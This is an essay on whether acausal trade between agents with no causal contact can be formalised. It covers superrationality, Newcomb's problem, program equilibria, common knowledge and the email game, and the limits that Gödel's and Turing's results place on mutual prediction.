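# Can acausal trade be formalised? Mutual reasoning, common knowledge and the limits set by Gödel and Turing

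## What is acausal trade, and where does the endless regress come from?

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who have no causal contact, so neither can send the other a message, a payment or a threat. Each reasons about how the other decides, and on that basis does something the other wants. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and much of it was developed on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. The forum's reference entry, *Acausal Trade*, extends the idea to agents with no direct evidence that their partner exists.

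Formalising acausal trade means writing down exactly what such agents compute or prove, and then showing that they end up cooperating. This is difficult because each agent's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. To predict B's choice, A has to work out what B expects A to do, which depends on what B thinks A expects of B, and so on, with no obvious place to stop.

### Two civilisations that never meet

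Suppose that civilisations A and B live so far apart that no light from either will ever reach the other. A wants forests to exist and B wants diamonds to exist, anywhere, even in places they can never observe. A has the resources to grow one forest or make two diamonds, while B can grow two forests or make one diamond. If each produces what it wants, there will be one forest and one diamond, but if each produces what the other wants, there will be two of each.

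Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Universes can specialize*, argues that gains of this kind could be astronomically large, because different universes would suit different goods, and likens producing only what you prefer to defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For the forests and diamonds the likeness is exact. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose, without consulting, to cooperate or to defect. Let "cooperate" mean making the other side's good and "defect" mean making your own, and count a point for each unit of the good you value:

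| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A defects** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

The 3 in the corner is A's own forest plus the two that B grew. The game is one-shot, meaning the players make this choice only once, so neither can punish the other later or build a reputation.

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives A one more point in both cases, so in game theory it is said to dominate cooperating. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its act will cause. A can't change what happens in B's region, so on this theory A should defect. B reasons the same way, so each gets 1 when both could have had 2.

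Many people doubt an earlier step, that A could care about forests it will never see. The reply on LessWrong is that people already care about strangers in distant countries and about the suffering of people long dead. This seems to make the preference intelligible, though it hardly shows that anyone ought to have it, and Stein-Perlman concedes in reply to a reader that the basic case for trade depends on such preferences. We can take the payoffs as given when considering the logical question.

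### Superrationality

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist, made the argument for cooperating anyway in the 1960s, before it had its name. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes a later version by J. V. Howard, which has the same payoffs of 2 for joint cooperation and 1 for joint defection. Its premises already contain the regress, since both players are completely rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Whatever the first player decides, the second will therefore decide too, just as two good students who do the same sum reach the same answer. That leaves only joint cooperation and joint defection as possible outcomes, and 2 is better than 1.

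The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named this argument "superrationality" in a 1983 column for *Scientific American*. Superrationality means choosing on the assumption that agents who reason alike will choose alike. Hofstadter (1985) recounts in *Metamagical Themas* that the column began with a letter to twenty friends. Each had to choose once between C (cooperate) and D (defect), and that choice would apply against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two C's would earn both players $3, two D's would earn both $1, and a mismatch would earn the defector $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would therefore collect $57 if everyone chose C and $19 if everyone chose D.

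Hofstadter argues for C by comparing the dilemma to arithmetic. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. Suppose the girl first writes 49 and then corrects it. Her correction doesn't change the boy's answer, which is already sealed in an envelope, but it should change her estimate of what he wrote. Likewise, Hofstadter argues, if the dilemma has an answer that can be reached by reason, it is the same for everyone, so either all the players choose C or all choose D.

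Fourteen of the twenty defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. The cooperators Hofstadter quotes had not followed the argument either. One flipped a coin, and another did not want to go on record as a defector. The physicist Sidney Nagel, who had lost sleep over the letter, defected, reasoning that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". The result counts against the premise as applied to people, since twenty bright correspondents with the same letter plainly did not reason alike, but it cannot settle whether the argument is valid.

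The argument itself also has a gap, because a causal decision theorist can agree that all rational players will reach the same answer and still say that the answer is D. To get from "we will all choose the same" to "so choose C", a player has to compare the world where everyone reasons their way to C with the world where everyone reasons their way to D, and treat that comparison as a ground for choosing, which Nagel would not do. LessWrong's separate entry on superrationality notes that Hofstadter never published a full theory, and draws from his examples the rule that in a symmetric game you should reason as if you controlled the other player's policy too. Whether that rule is rational is the main point in dispute between causal decision theory and its rivals.

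### From copies to trading partners

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969, raises the same dispute. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and you can take either the opaque box alone or both. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. The causal reasoner takes both because the choice can't change what is already in the boxes, but people who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with the million.

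An acausal trader, A, is in the same position as the chooser in Newcomb's problem, because its partner's behaviour depends on a prediction of what A will do. But A must also predict its partner, which is itself predicting A. Newcomb's predictor avoids this difficulty because no one is predicting it.

In *Good and Real*, Gary Drescher defended taking the single box. According to LessWrong, Drescher also built an ethical system on the same basis, "acausal subjunctive morality", for agents who are identical or at least similar. Such an agent can infer what the other will probably do from facts about its own behaviour or source code. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applies this idea to civilisations elsewhere in a very large universe, arguing that if we take their values into account, those who reason as we do are more likely to take ours into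 account.

The LessWrong account of trade goes further, because the partners need not be identical or similar, or want the same things. It treats acausal trade as a special case of updateless decision theory, in which an agent works out which decision procedure would do best across all the situations it might find itself in, then follows it. *Timeline of decision theory* traces the theory to a post by Wei Dai in August 2009. LessWrong lists several ways one trader might predict another. It might know the other's source code, know that the two minds are alike, simulate the other, or analyse its behaviour without simulating it. Or it might know only that the other is a powerful optimiser with a certain goal, and work out what the best program for that goal would do.

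Once B has settled on growing forests, A might cheat by backing out at the last moment. The reply on LessWrong is that a good enough predictor would have foreseen this and would not have grown the forests. That is a fair reply, but it makes the whole scheme depend on mutual prediction.

### The regress

Suppose A is willing to make diamonds if B will grow forests in return. Believing that B will cooperate doesn't by itself give A a reason to cooperate, because in the table A would get 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. A has a reason to cooperate only if it believes that B's cooperation depends on how A decides. So A needs to know how B decides, and B decides by working out how A decides. A's choice then depends on its prediction of B, which depends on what A thinks B predicts about A, which depends on what A thinks B thinks A predicts about B, and so on forever.

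The problem is most concrete when the agents predict each other by simulation. A runs a copy of B to see what it does. That copy decides by running a copy of A, which runs another copy of B. Each copy waits for the one inside it, so none ever returns an answer. Barasz and colleagues give this as the reason the obvious program, "simulate the opponent and respond in kind", fails when it plays against a copy of itself. In *Help me understand*, a sceptical post about trade across universes, a reader of Ebtekar (2025) raised the same objection but allowed that the regress could be avoided with computing power that grows without bound, or with a way to prove facts about the other universe without simulating all of it.

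Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematical games for *Scientific American* and was one of Hofstadter's twenty friends, defected with regret. He had run into a slightly different problem: "If they all do X, then I should do Y", but then the others will anticipate Y and do Z. The answer changes at every step, so even a player who could finish the infinite chain might not end up with an answer.

Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, turn the complaint into an argument that the puzzles are meaningless. In Newcomb's problem, you believe that the predictor has predicted how many boxes you will take in your circumstances. Those circumstances include this same belief, so spelling them out means stating the belief again, and so on. For the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, they reason that A's payoff depends on whether B cooperates, and that any player cooperates only if she believes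 her opponent will. Since players also believe whatever follows from their beliefs, A's payoff depends on whether B believes that A believes that B believes, without end. They conclude that nobody can grasp an infinitely long condition, and so nobody understands the game.

This conclusion is too strong. The four cells of the table describe the game completely, and A's payoff depends on what B does, whatever B's reasons were. The regress enters with the players' reasoning. It is a real difficulty there, but a condition can be comprehensible even if you can unpack it for ever. The equation x = 1 + x/2 mentions x on both sides. If you keep replacing x with the right-hand side, you get 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on without end, yet x = 2 satisfies the equation. Mathematicians call such a solution a fixed point. Some self-referring conditions have one fixed point, some have several, and some, like x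 = x + 1, have none. Gardner's oscillation also has none. Two agents who each cooperate exactly when they expect the other to cooperate have two fixed points, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the description. So besides showing that a fixed point exists, we need something that determines which one the agents reach when there are several.

Hofstadter thought that the regress resolves itself. Superrational thinkers, "by recursive definition", take into account that they are in a group of superrational thinkers. He compares them to the electrons of quantum physics, whose behaviour involves an endless cascade of virtual particles that nevertheless resolves all at once. The players likewise see the consequences "in a finite swoop". This comparison doesn't provide a procedure that a player could carry out. Hofstadter's players can reach an answer because of symmetry. If all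 the answers must be the same, a player can skip the chain of reasoning and compare two outcomes. The forest-lovers and the diamond-lovers lack that shortcut, because they may differ in everything except that each could do the other some good.

A player also cannot cut the chain off after a few steps and assume the rest does not matter. Hofstadter describes a game, invented by the logician Bob Wolf, in which twenty people sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everybody gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Obviously nobody should push. Yet one player might waver a little, and if I can think of that, so can the others. They then waver too, which makes a push much more likely and my own restraint more foolish. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and observes that cleverer players fall into it faster. Common knowledge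 would keep the doubt from starting, if agents could have it. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

### The appeal to Gödel and Turing

The objection so far is that the chain never ends. Sceptics add that closing it is logically impossible, citing two theorems from the 1930s, one by Kurt Gödel and one by Alan Turing.

A formal system consists of a precise language, a list of starting assumptions called axioms, and mechanical rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, which deals with the whole numbers. A proof is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by a rule, so a computer can check a proof without understanding it.

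Gödel found a way to express statements about arithmetic's proofs within arithmetic itself. Give every symbol a code, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=". The formula 0=0 then has the codes 1, 2, 1, and 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90 can serve as its Gödel number. Since 90 splits into primes in only one way, anyone can recover the formula from it. Proofs can be numbered by the same method, so "this formula has a proof" becomes a statement about numbers. Computer programs can be numbered this way too, so a program can take another program, or itself, as input.

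A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that any consistent system that can do arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, leaves some true statements unproved and cannot prove its own consistency. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. The proof is a diagonal argument, which builds an object that does the opposite of whatever anyone predicts about it.

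This looks fatal to acausal trade. If B is a program, A has to predict what it will do, and no method can do that for all programs. If A looks for a proof that B will cooperate, B's cooperation might be a truth that A's system cannot prove. A cannot even prove that its own system is consistent. Worse, B might work out what A predicts and then do the opposite, which is Gardner's whirlpool stated as a theorem.

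Both theorems, however, rule out only a single method that succeeds in *every* case. A method may still succeed on a great many programs, including the one A faces. Barasz and colleagues, for instance, work with agents that provably halt on every input.

Loops of mutual prediction and undecidability can each occur without the other. *Prediction feedback is not the same as undecidability*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, gives an example of undecidability without such a loop. For any program e, we can write a second program that runs e on e's own text, stops if that run stops, and otherwise runs for ever. The second program predicts nobody, and nobody's prediction of it affects what it does. Still, a method that could tell, for every e, whether the second program stops would solve the halting problem. Conversely, two simple programs that simulate each other can loop for ever, although any programmer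 can easily see that they will.

### Program games

To find out whether the theorems block cooperation, logicians and game theorists needed a setting in which "A knows how B reasons" has an exact meaning. Ken Binmore supplied one in the 1980s. In the passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, he argues that a rational player should be able to cope with opponents who think differently, and to exploit those who play badly, instead of assuming that everyone is a copy of himself. If the players are Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, they can exchange Gödel numbers before they play. Binmore still thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational.

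The result is the program game, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then picks an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but Howard and the economist Preston McAfee had already found the simplest cooperative example in the 1980s, a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. If both players submit it, both get 2. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium.

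Defection no longer dominates here, although the payoffs have not changed. In the original table, B's action is held fixed while A compares the alternatives, but in the program game B's action can depend on which program A chooses. No signal passes between the two programs while they run, because their texts together determine both actions. Choosing a program is thus close to the choice an acausal trader makes under updateless decision theory. In LessWrong's toy example, the task is likewise to find the string of code that would best serve a given goal, averaged over the universes in which that code might run.

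CliqueBot is more or less Rapoport's argument in code, and it inherits the restriction to copies. Two CliqueBots whose authors numbered their symbols differently will defect against each other. Mutual defection is an equilibrium as well, if both players submit programs that always defect. A program that could trade with a stranger would have to work out what unfamiliar code will do, either by running it, which brings back the simulation loop, or by proving something about it, which brings in Gödel. (A result called Löb's theorem turns out to make proof far more promising than it sounds.)

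Letting the programs read each other's code makes agreement easier, which is much of the assumption's appeal as a starting point. If two programs could not reach an agreement even with each other's full text, we would not expect much of agents who have to guess. But the two civilisations in the story never exchange source code, and doing so would itself be a causal contact. *"Fully" acausal trade* (Armstrong, 2019) draws a related line between a copy of yourself in the next room, whom you will deal with after you have both chosen, and a copy in another universe, whom you will never deal with. The program game is closer to the first case. A can never observe B, so it has to estimate from general knowledge whether anyone out there wants diamonds and can grow forests. LessWrong suggests that A weight its favours by the probability that such a partner exists. Readers of *Who's Afraid of Acausal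 Trades?* (edgecase64, 2026) objected that there are far too many possible partners for even a superintelligence to model.

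## Does coordination need common knowledge, and can finite agents have it?

Wolf's button-pushers lacked common knowledge. Whether traders who never meet could have anything like it depends on what common knowledge is and where it comes from.

### Two definitions

The usual definition of common knowledge is an infinite list of levels. Level 1 holds when everyone knows the fact, level 2 when everyone knows that level 1 holds, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), Nozick described the idea in a 1963 dissertation, and the philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis in a 1969 book about conventions.

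*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) discusses a puzzle that shows why the higher levels matter. Two children, Alice and Bob, both have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father repeatedly asks whether either can prove that they are muddy. Both know that at least one of them is muddy, so level 1 holds. But Alice doesn't know that Bob knows this, because if she were clean he would see no mud, so level 2 fails and they will answer no for ever. If their father first announces that at least one of them is muddy, both still say no the first time he asks. Alice can then reason that Bob would have said yes if she were clean, and Bob can reason likewise, so both say yes the second time. The announcement told them nothing new about the mud, but it let each know that the other knew at least one of them was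 muddy. Telling each child in secret would not have done this.

As Halpern and Moses describe it, the announcement puts the children in a state, E, that holds exactly when everyone knows both the fact and E, so they don't have to learn infinitely many facts one after another. E is a fixed point, like the solution of x = 1 + x/2, and repeatedly substituting its definition into itself produces every level on the list. The condition has more than one solution, since a state that never obtains satisfies it trivially. Common knowledge is the greatest solution, the one that holds wherever any of the others does. In *Three views of common knowledge*, Barwise prefers the fixed point as an analysis of the everyday notion and shows that it isn't always equivalent to the list, though it is in the model below.

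In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann formulated common knowledge in a way that makes it easy to compute. Suppose the world has six possible states, numbered 1 to 6, and the fact holds in all of them except 4. A cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, or 5 from 6. B cannot tell 2 from 3 but recognises every other state. An agent knows something when it is true in every state the agent cannot rule out.

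| | Holds in states |
|---|---|
| The fact | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| Level 1: both know the fact | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| Level 2: both know that level 1 holds | 1, 5, 6 |
| Level 3 | 5, 6 |
| Level 4 and every later level | 5, 6 |

In state 1 the first two levels hold and the third fails, because A cannot rule out state 2. In state 2, B could not rule out state 3, and in state 3, A could not rule out state 4, where the fact is false. In states 5 and 6 every level holds. We don't have to check every level, because each level holds only in states where the previous one holds, and once two levels in a row hold in exactly the same states, all later levels do too. Aumann's shortcut is to start from the actual state, add every state that either agent could confuse with one already included, and stop when there is nothing left to add. The fact is common knowledge if it is true throughout the resulting block.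 From state 5 the block is {5, 6}, and from state 1 it is {1, 2, 3, 4}.

Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, finds little force in many writers' objection that a finite mind cannot hold infinitely many beliefs. His single belief that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus covers infinitely many others, since for every number n above zero he believes that nobody has seen Santa Claus exactly n times. Lewis's answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the levels of common knowledge are reasons to believe, which an agent may never turn into actual beliefs, and that a short list of conditions generates all of them. There must be a state of affairs that everyone has reason to believe holds, that gives everyone reason to think the others believe it holds too, and that indicates the fact in question. The agents must also know that they share standards of reasoning.

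### Two generals

Even if the length of the list is harmless, common knowledge may be impossible to reach. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose, so neither general will attack unless sure the other will. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn. The messenger gets through, but A doesn't know that, so B sends back an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived. Each delivery adds only one level of knowledge, so there is always another level missing.

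Halpern and Moses prove that no number of deliveries is enough. With no deliveries there is no attack. Suppose k deliveries are never enough, but some plan has the generals attack after k + 1. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if that message goes missing. So k deliveries would be enough, which contradicts the assumption.

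They then trace the failure to a lack of common knowledge. If a plan ensures that the generals only attack together, then whenever they attack, they have common knowledge that they are attacking. But when any message may be lost, the generals can only have common knowledge of what would have been common knowledge if no message had arrived. So under such a plan they never attack.

Even with reliable messengers, A and B can fail to reach common knowledge. Suppose each message arrives at some point within a second, but doesn't state when A sent it. Then each further round of "A knows that B knows" takes another second, so the infinite list is never completed. Common knowledge has to begin for everyone at the same instant. A shared clock and a time-stamped message would make that possible, but in practice nothing is perfectly simultaneous. Strictly speaking, even the muddy children never attain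 common knowledge, because they don't take in their father's words at exactly the same moment.

Common knowledge therefore looks both necessary for agreement and impossible to get. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) offers two ways around this. One is to describe time more coarsely, so that children who hear the father within a few milliseconds of each other count as hearing him together. This is legitimate if the behaviour we care about is the same in the finer description, as it is in the puzzle unless we require the children to answer at the same instant. The other is to accept looser coordination, such as two attacks within an hour of each other, which reliable messengers make possible. The paper also shows that if each agent has only finitely many possible internal states, common knowledge is equivalent to level k for some large enough k. The generals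 cannot reach that level either, so the obstacle is not that common knowledge involves infinitely many levels.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) showed that players who weigh the odds may do no better than the generals, who insist on certainty. In a simpler version that Lederman presents, a fair coin decides whether two players, Row and Column, face a good game or a bad one. Each can play safe and get 0 whatever happens, or take a risk. A player who takes the risk gains 1 if the game is good and the other player takes it too, and loses 2 otherwise. The risk is therefore worth taking only for a player who is more than two-thirds sure that the game is good and that the other will take it too.

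Only Row sees the coin. If the game is good, Row's computer sends a message to Column's, and each computer then automatically answers every message it receives until one fails to arrive. Each message has, say, a 10 per cent chance of failing. At the end, each player sees only how many messages their own computer sent.

- If Row has sent none, the game is bad, and Row plays safe.
- If Column has sent none, either the game is bad (probability 0.5) or it is good and the first message failed (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). The odds are ten to one that the game is bad, so Column plays safe.
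- If Row has sent one, either it failed (0.1) or it arrived and the reply failed (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The odds are 10 to 9 that Column heard nothing and will play safe. Row can be at most 9/19, or 47 per cent, sure that Column will take the risk, so Row plays safe.
- If Column has sent one, either it failed (0.1) or Row's next message did (0.09). By the same sum, Column plays safe.

The calculation repeats at every later count, so neither player ever takes the risk. In about 35 per cent of good games at least ten messages get through. The players then know that the game is good, and know several levels deep that they know it, and they still play safe. A better network would not help, because a player whose last message got no answer will always think it a little likelier that the message failed than that the reply did. (Each step of the argument also relies on the players knowing one another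 to be rational, one level deeper each time, and that assumption has problems of its own.)

### Being nearly sure

In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a weaker standard than common knowledge. An agent p-believes something if it assigns it a probability of at least p. A fact is common p-belief when some condition E holds such that, whenever E holds, everyone p-believes both E and the fact. This definition has the same fixed-point form as common knowledge, with "p-believes" in place of "knows".

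To see how it helps, suppose that Row's computer sends a single message and Column's never replies. If the message arrives, Column is certain that the game is good, and Row is 90 per cent sure that the message arrived. That the game is good is then common 0.9-belief, and 0.9 is above two-thirds. Suppose Row takes the risk in every good game, and Column takes it whenever a message arrives. Row averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 in good games, against 0 for playing safe, and Column also does best by sticking to the plan. So they can coordinate with less communication than before. The automatic replies did harm because a missing reply gave Row reason to think the message had failed, which can't happen when Row expects no reply.

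This fits Rubinstein's remark in his original paper that coordination becomes possible if the players are sure the messages will stop at some fixed number. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* achieves coordination through a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and concludes that the communication protocol matters more than the number of levels. Lederman notes that even with unlimited replies, players can coordinate after finitely many messages if they have only common p-belief in one another's rationality, for suitable values of p. However, *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's result still holds with more realistic timing and in some cases with more than two players. Near-certainty is enough for coordination in many games, but this depends on the payoffs and the protocol.

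### Is common knowledge needed at all?

Lederman (2018), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, goes further and argues that common knowledge doesn't explain human coordination. Two generals who had exchanged seventeen messages promising to attack could hardly excuse staying in camp by telling the king that seventeen wasn't enough. Or suppose they exchange no messages, but an angel visits each of them separately and truthfully says that the other will attack. Both can then rationally attack without any idea what the other knows, because each needs only to believe that the other will attack.

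Lederman suggests that people usually form such beliefs by judging the situation. Each general estimates how likely the other is to attack after a given number of messages. The estimate rises quickly towards certainty, and each attacks once it is high enough. Some generals may think about what the other is thinking, perhaps two or three levels deep, but none needs the whole list.

A second example is meant to show that common knowledge can be missing even when everything is in plain view. Two contestants on a game show look at a sapling, and each has a hidden button. If the sapling is taller than 6 inches and both press, each wins $1,000,000, but anyone who presses alone, or when the sapling is too short, pays $10,000. The sapling is 5 feet 10 inches tall, so obviously both should press. Suppose each contestant can judge its height to within 6 inches and the other's best guess to within 1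 inch. Each then knows that the sapling is at least 5 feet 4 inches tall, but knows only that the other knows it to be at least 5 feet 3, because the other's guess may be an inch lower. Each further level takes off another inch, and by the 59th level the lower limit is 6 inches. The contestants therefore lack common knowledge that the sapling is tall enough, but they press anyway.

Following Fagin and colleagues, one could reply that a coarser description of heights restores common knowledge. Lederman's answer to such arguments is that these models are convenient simplifications, like treating a planet as a point, and that their convenience isn't evidence about anyone's mind. This seems right as a claim about human psychology. But it makes coordination depend entirely on the belief that the other will act, and the generals hold that belief because they have spent their lives among people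 who mean what they write.

### What people infer from a public event

People seem to infer very deep levels of knowledge when an event is public, whatever role the inference plays in their behaviour. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, August 2026) reports two studies of this. In one, 60 people read short stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. For example, a car crashes in front of the garden they share. In the public version, both are standing there. In another version, Sally's roommate calls to tell her about the crash and that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know about the call. In a third, the roommate then tells Edward about the call, so each knows that the other knows.

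Participants rated from 1 to 100 how certain they were that Edward was thinking various things, from "A car crash just happened" to sentences with six layers of knowing about knowing. In the public versions, the average rating was 87.7 for the event itself and 76.2, 74.1 and 72.5 for two, four and six layers. Ratings for the deeper layers were far lower in the other versions. De Freitas and colleagues also showed participants a sentence with 18 layers, which nobody could be expected to follow, and asked which of three commentators they agreed with. The first thought the characters had the knowledge however many layers were added, the second thought they did not, and the third had no idea. For public events, 63.3 per cent sided with the first commentator, compared with 23.3 per cent when only Sally knew that the other knew. The second study showed 57 people cartoons of two security guards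 who see a student spill coffee in a library. In that study, 89.5 per cent sided with the first commentator when the guards stood in full view of each other, and 17.5 per cent did when each watched unseen.

The participants also made two kinds of error. They lost confidence as the number of layers increased, even where the logic was the same at every depth, which the paper calls recursion collapse. They also credited characters with deep knowledge that the story did not support, which it calls recursion extrapolation. When the guards watched unseen, participants still rated the embedded beliefs between 30 and 36, though reluctance to use the bottom of the scale may explain part of this. Two of the three researchers made the same mistake while designing the second study, until the third noticed.

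The samples were small, and the participants judged characters in stories but did not have to coordinate themselves. The studies therefore can't settle whether the inference drives behaviour, which Lederman doubts. But the way participants handled the 18-layer sentence suggests that people see that an event is public and conclude that any level would hold, rather than working through the levels one at a time. This is close to the fixed-point definition.

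### No channel and no public event

One self-referring state can generate the whole infinite list, so the list is not in itself an obstacle for the two civilisations, A and B. But they lack the usual source of common knowledge. Halpern and Moses, following the psychologists Clark and Marshall, describe two ways a group can gain it. Its members may be present together at an event, like the father's announcement, or they may belong to a community whose members all have the information already, as licensed drivers know what a red light means. A and B can never witness anything together, so they have only the information each already holds.

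The theorem about unreliable messengers gives some idea of how much that could be. Whatever is common knowledge between the generals would have been common knowledge without any messages, and A and B exchange none. Under the definition used for the six states, anything true in every possible state is common knowledge, including the truths of arithmetic. But this definition counts agents as knowing theorems that they could never work out. Agents with real limits would have to find the proofs, which is one reason why attempts to close the regress turn to proof, or replace the public event with shared reasoning. Some possible states contain no partner who wants diamonds and can grow forests, so A and B can have at most common p-belief that such a partner exists, with p as high as their general knowledge of the universe allows.

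Lederman's argument also helps acausal traders less than it helps the generals. Each general wants to attack if the other does, so a belief about what the other will do is enough. A would need more than an angel's word that B will grow forests. A has to believe that B's choice depends on how A decides, and has no past dealings with B from which to learn that.

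## What does the halting problem forbid a player who predicts another?

A could justify such a belief by working out what B's program will do. But by Turing's theorem, no method can predict every opponent, even when A can read all of B's code. The proof takes only a few lines when stated in terms of a game.

### The contrarian opponent

Suppose someone has written a perfect predictor for A to use, called Seer. Given the text of any program that A might face, Seer stops after a finite time and prints C or D, and the program always goes on to make that move against A. Now consider an opponent, Contrarian, with three instructions:

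1. Write out your own text.
2. Run Seer on that text.
3. If Seer prints C, defect. If Seer prints D, cooperate.

Contrarian always makes a move, because Seer always stops. But it is never the move Seer printed, so Seer isn't a perfect predictor. This doesn't depend on how Seer works, so a better predictor would also fail against a version of Contrarian built around it.

A program can carry out the first instruction without quoting itself in full, which would require it to be longer than itself. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, does this with a program in two parts, a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. To produce its whole text, the program copies out the quoted part twice, first without the quotation marks and then with them. Howard's BASIC version has 37 lines: eighteen instructions, the same eighteen stored as data, and a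 line to mark the end. Howard used this method to write CliqueBot, but it works equally well for Contrarian.

The proof is about programs, but it may also apply to people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Turing argued that a Turing machine can compute anything for which there is an effective method, meaning a procedure that a person could carry out without insight or ingenuity. If he was right, anyone who predicts by following rules is in the same position as Seer, however long or subtle the rules are.

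We can also build Contrarian around A itself. It runs A's program to see how A would play against it, then makes the opposite move. If A always stops, the two never make the same move, so A must either cooperate with a defector or defect against a cooperator. A therefore cannot follow the policy a trader would most like to have, which is to cooperate with exactly those who cooperate in return.

A can choose which of these mistakes to make, though, and in the game of forests and diamonds one of them does A no harm. If A defects, Contrarian cooperates, and A gets 3 while Contrarian gets 0. The theorem limits what A can predict, but a failed prediction doesn't always lower A's payoff.

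### Will this program cooperate?

Contrarian is designed to defeat A's predictions, but prediction can also fail against programs that make no reference to A. The general result is Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s. It concerns properties that depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine in every case whether a given program has it.

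"Cooperates with A" is a property of this sort, and no general test for it exists. For any program P, one can write a program Q that ignores its opponent, runs P, and cooperates once P has stopped. Q cooperates with A exactly when P stops, so a test for cooperation would solve the halting problem. For example, P might search for a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture. A would then have to settle the conjecture to find out whether Q will cooperate.

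Properties of the text itself escape the theorem, so CliqueBot can still check for identical code.

### From Holmes and Moriarty to Turing machines

Economists met this difficulty before Turing had published anything. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, illustrated it with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes leaves London on a train to Dover and sees his enemy Moriarty on the platform. He can stay on to Dover or get out at Canterbury, the only stop on the way. Moriarty, who can hire a faster train, wants to be wherever Holmes gets out. If Holmes expects Moriarty to go to Dover, he should get out at Canterbury, but Moriarty can work that out and go to Canterbury, in which case Holmes should stay on. Morgenstern concluded that no amount of reasoning could end the chain, only an arbitrary decision. (Game theory's later answer was for both to choose at random.)

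Holmes has a good reason to act like Contrarian, since he escapes only if Moriarty mispredicts him. His contrary behaviour comes from the payoffs, so nobody has to build a perverse opponent to produce it.

By the 1980s game theorists still had not agreed on a definition of rational play. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, remarks that it is easy to name at least ten notions of equilibrium with a serious claim to be the right one. The second part of the paper, Binmore (1988), explores what it takes to model rational players as computing machines, like the ones that exchange Gödel numbers before they play.

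Markose (2003), in *Novelty And Surprises In Complex Adaptive System (CAS) Dynamics*, also credits Binmore with introducing the Liar, an opponent who falsifies whatever others predict. On this account, the players' failure to predict doesn't come from faulty reasoning, because a player who had an answer for the Liar would fall into contradiction. The paper also notes that the Liar can be sure of falsifying a prediction only if it can compute that prediction itself, just as Contrarian beats Seer because it can run Seer to the end. This limit matters more for trade than Markose's much larger claim that mutual hostility forces clever players to innovate.

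In 1990 Luca Anderlini proved that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. He showed that the result still holds if we ban perverse opponents and admit only machines that optimise in the economist's sense. He traced it to the impossibility of always deciding whether a player is rational. Rice's theorem would lead us to expect this impossibility if rationality depends only on what a player does.

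How much these results matter depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "always defect" is a best reply to every move, so it requires no prediction. In another game, two drivers meet on a narrow road and pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Driver A can run B's program on A's own source code and copy the answer. If B's program never halts, A's doesn't either, so the game needs a rule for what happens then. If the rule is that a car whose program never halts drifts left, both cars go left and pass safely. A therefore plays correctly against every opponent, including a contrarian one, because A's program no longer has to halt every time.

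If the rule is changed so that a silent A drifts left and a silent B drifts right, no program for A is safe against every opponent. A contrarian B will run A's program and choose the other side, and if A never answers, B doesn't either and they crash. The result depends on what happens when a player never answers, which the ordinary description of a game leaves out.

### When every response is allowed

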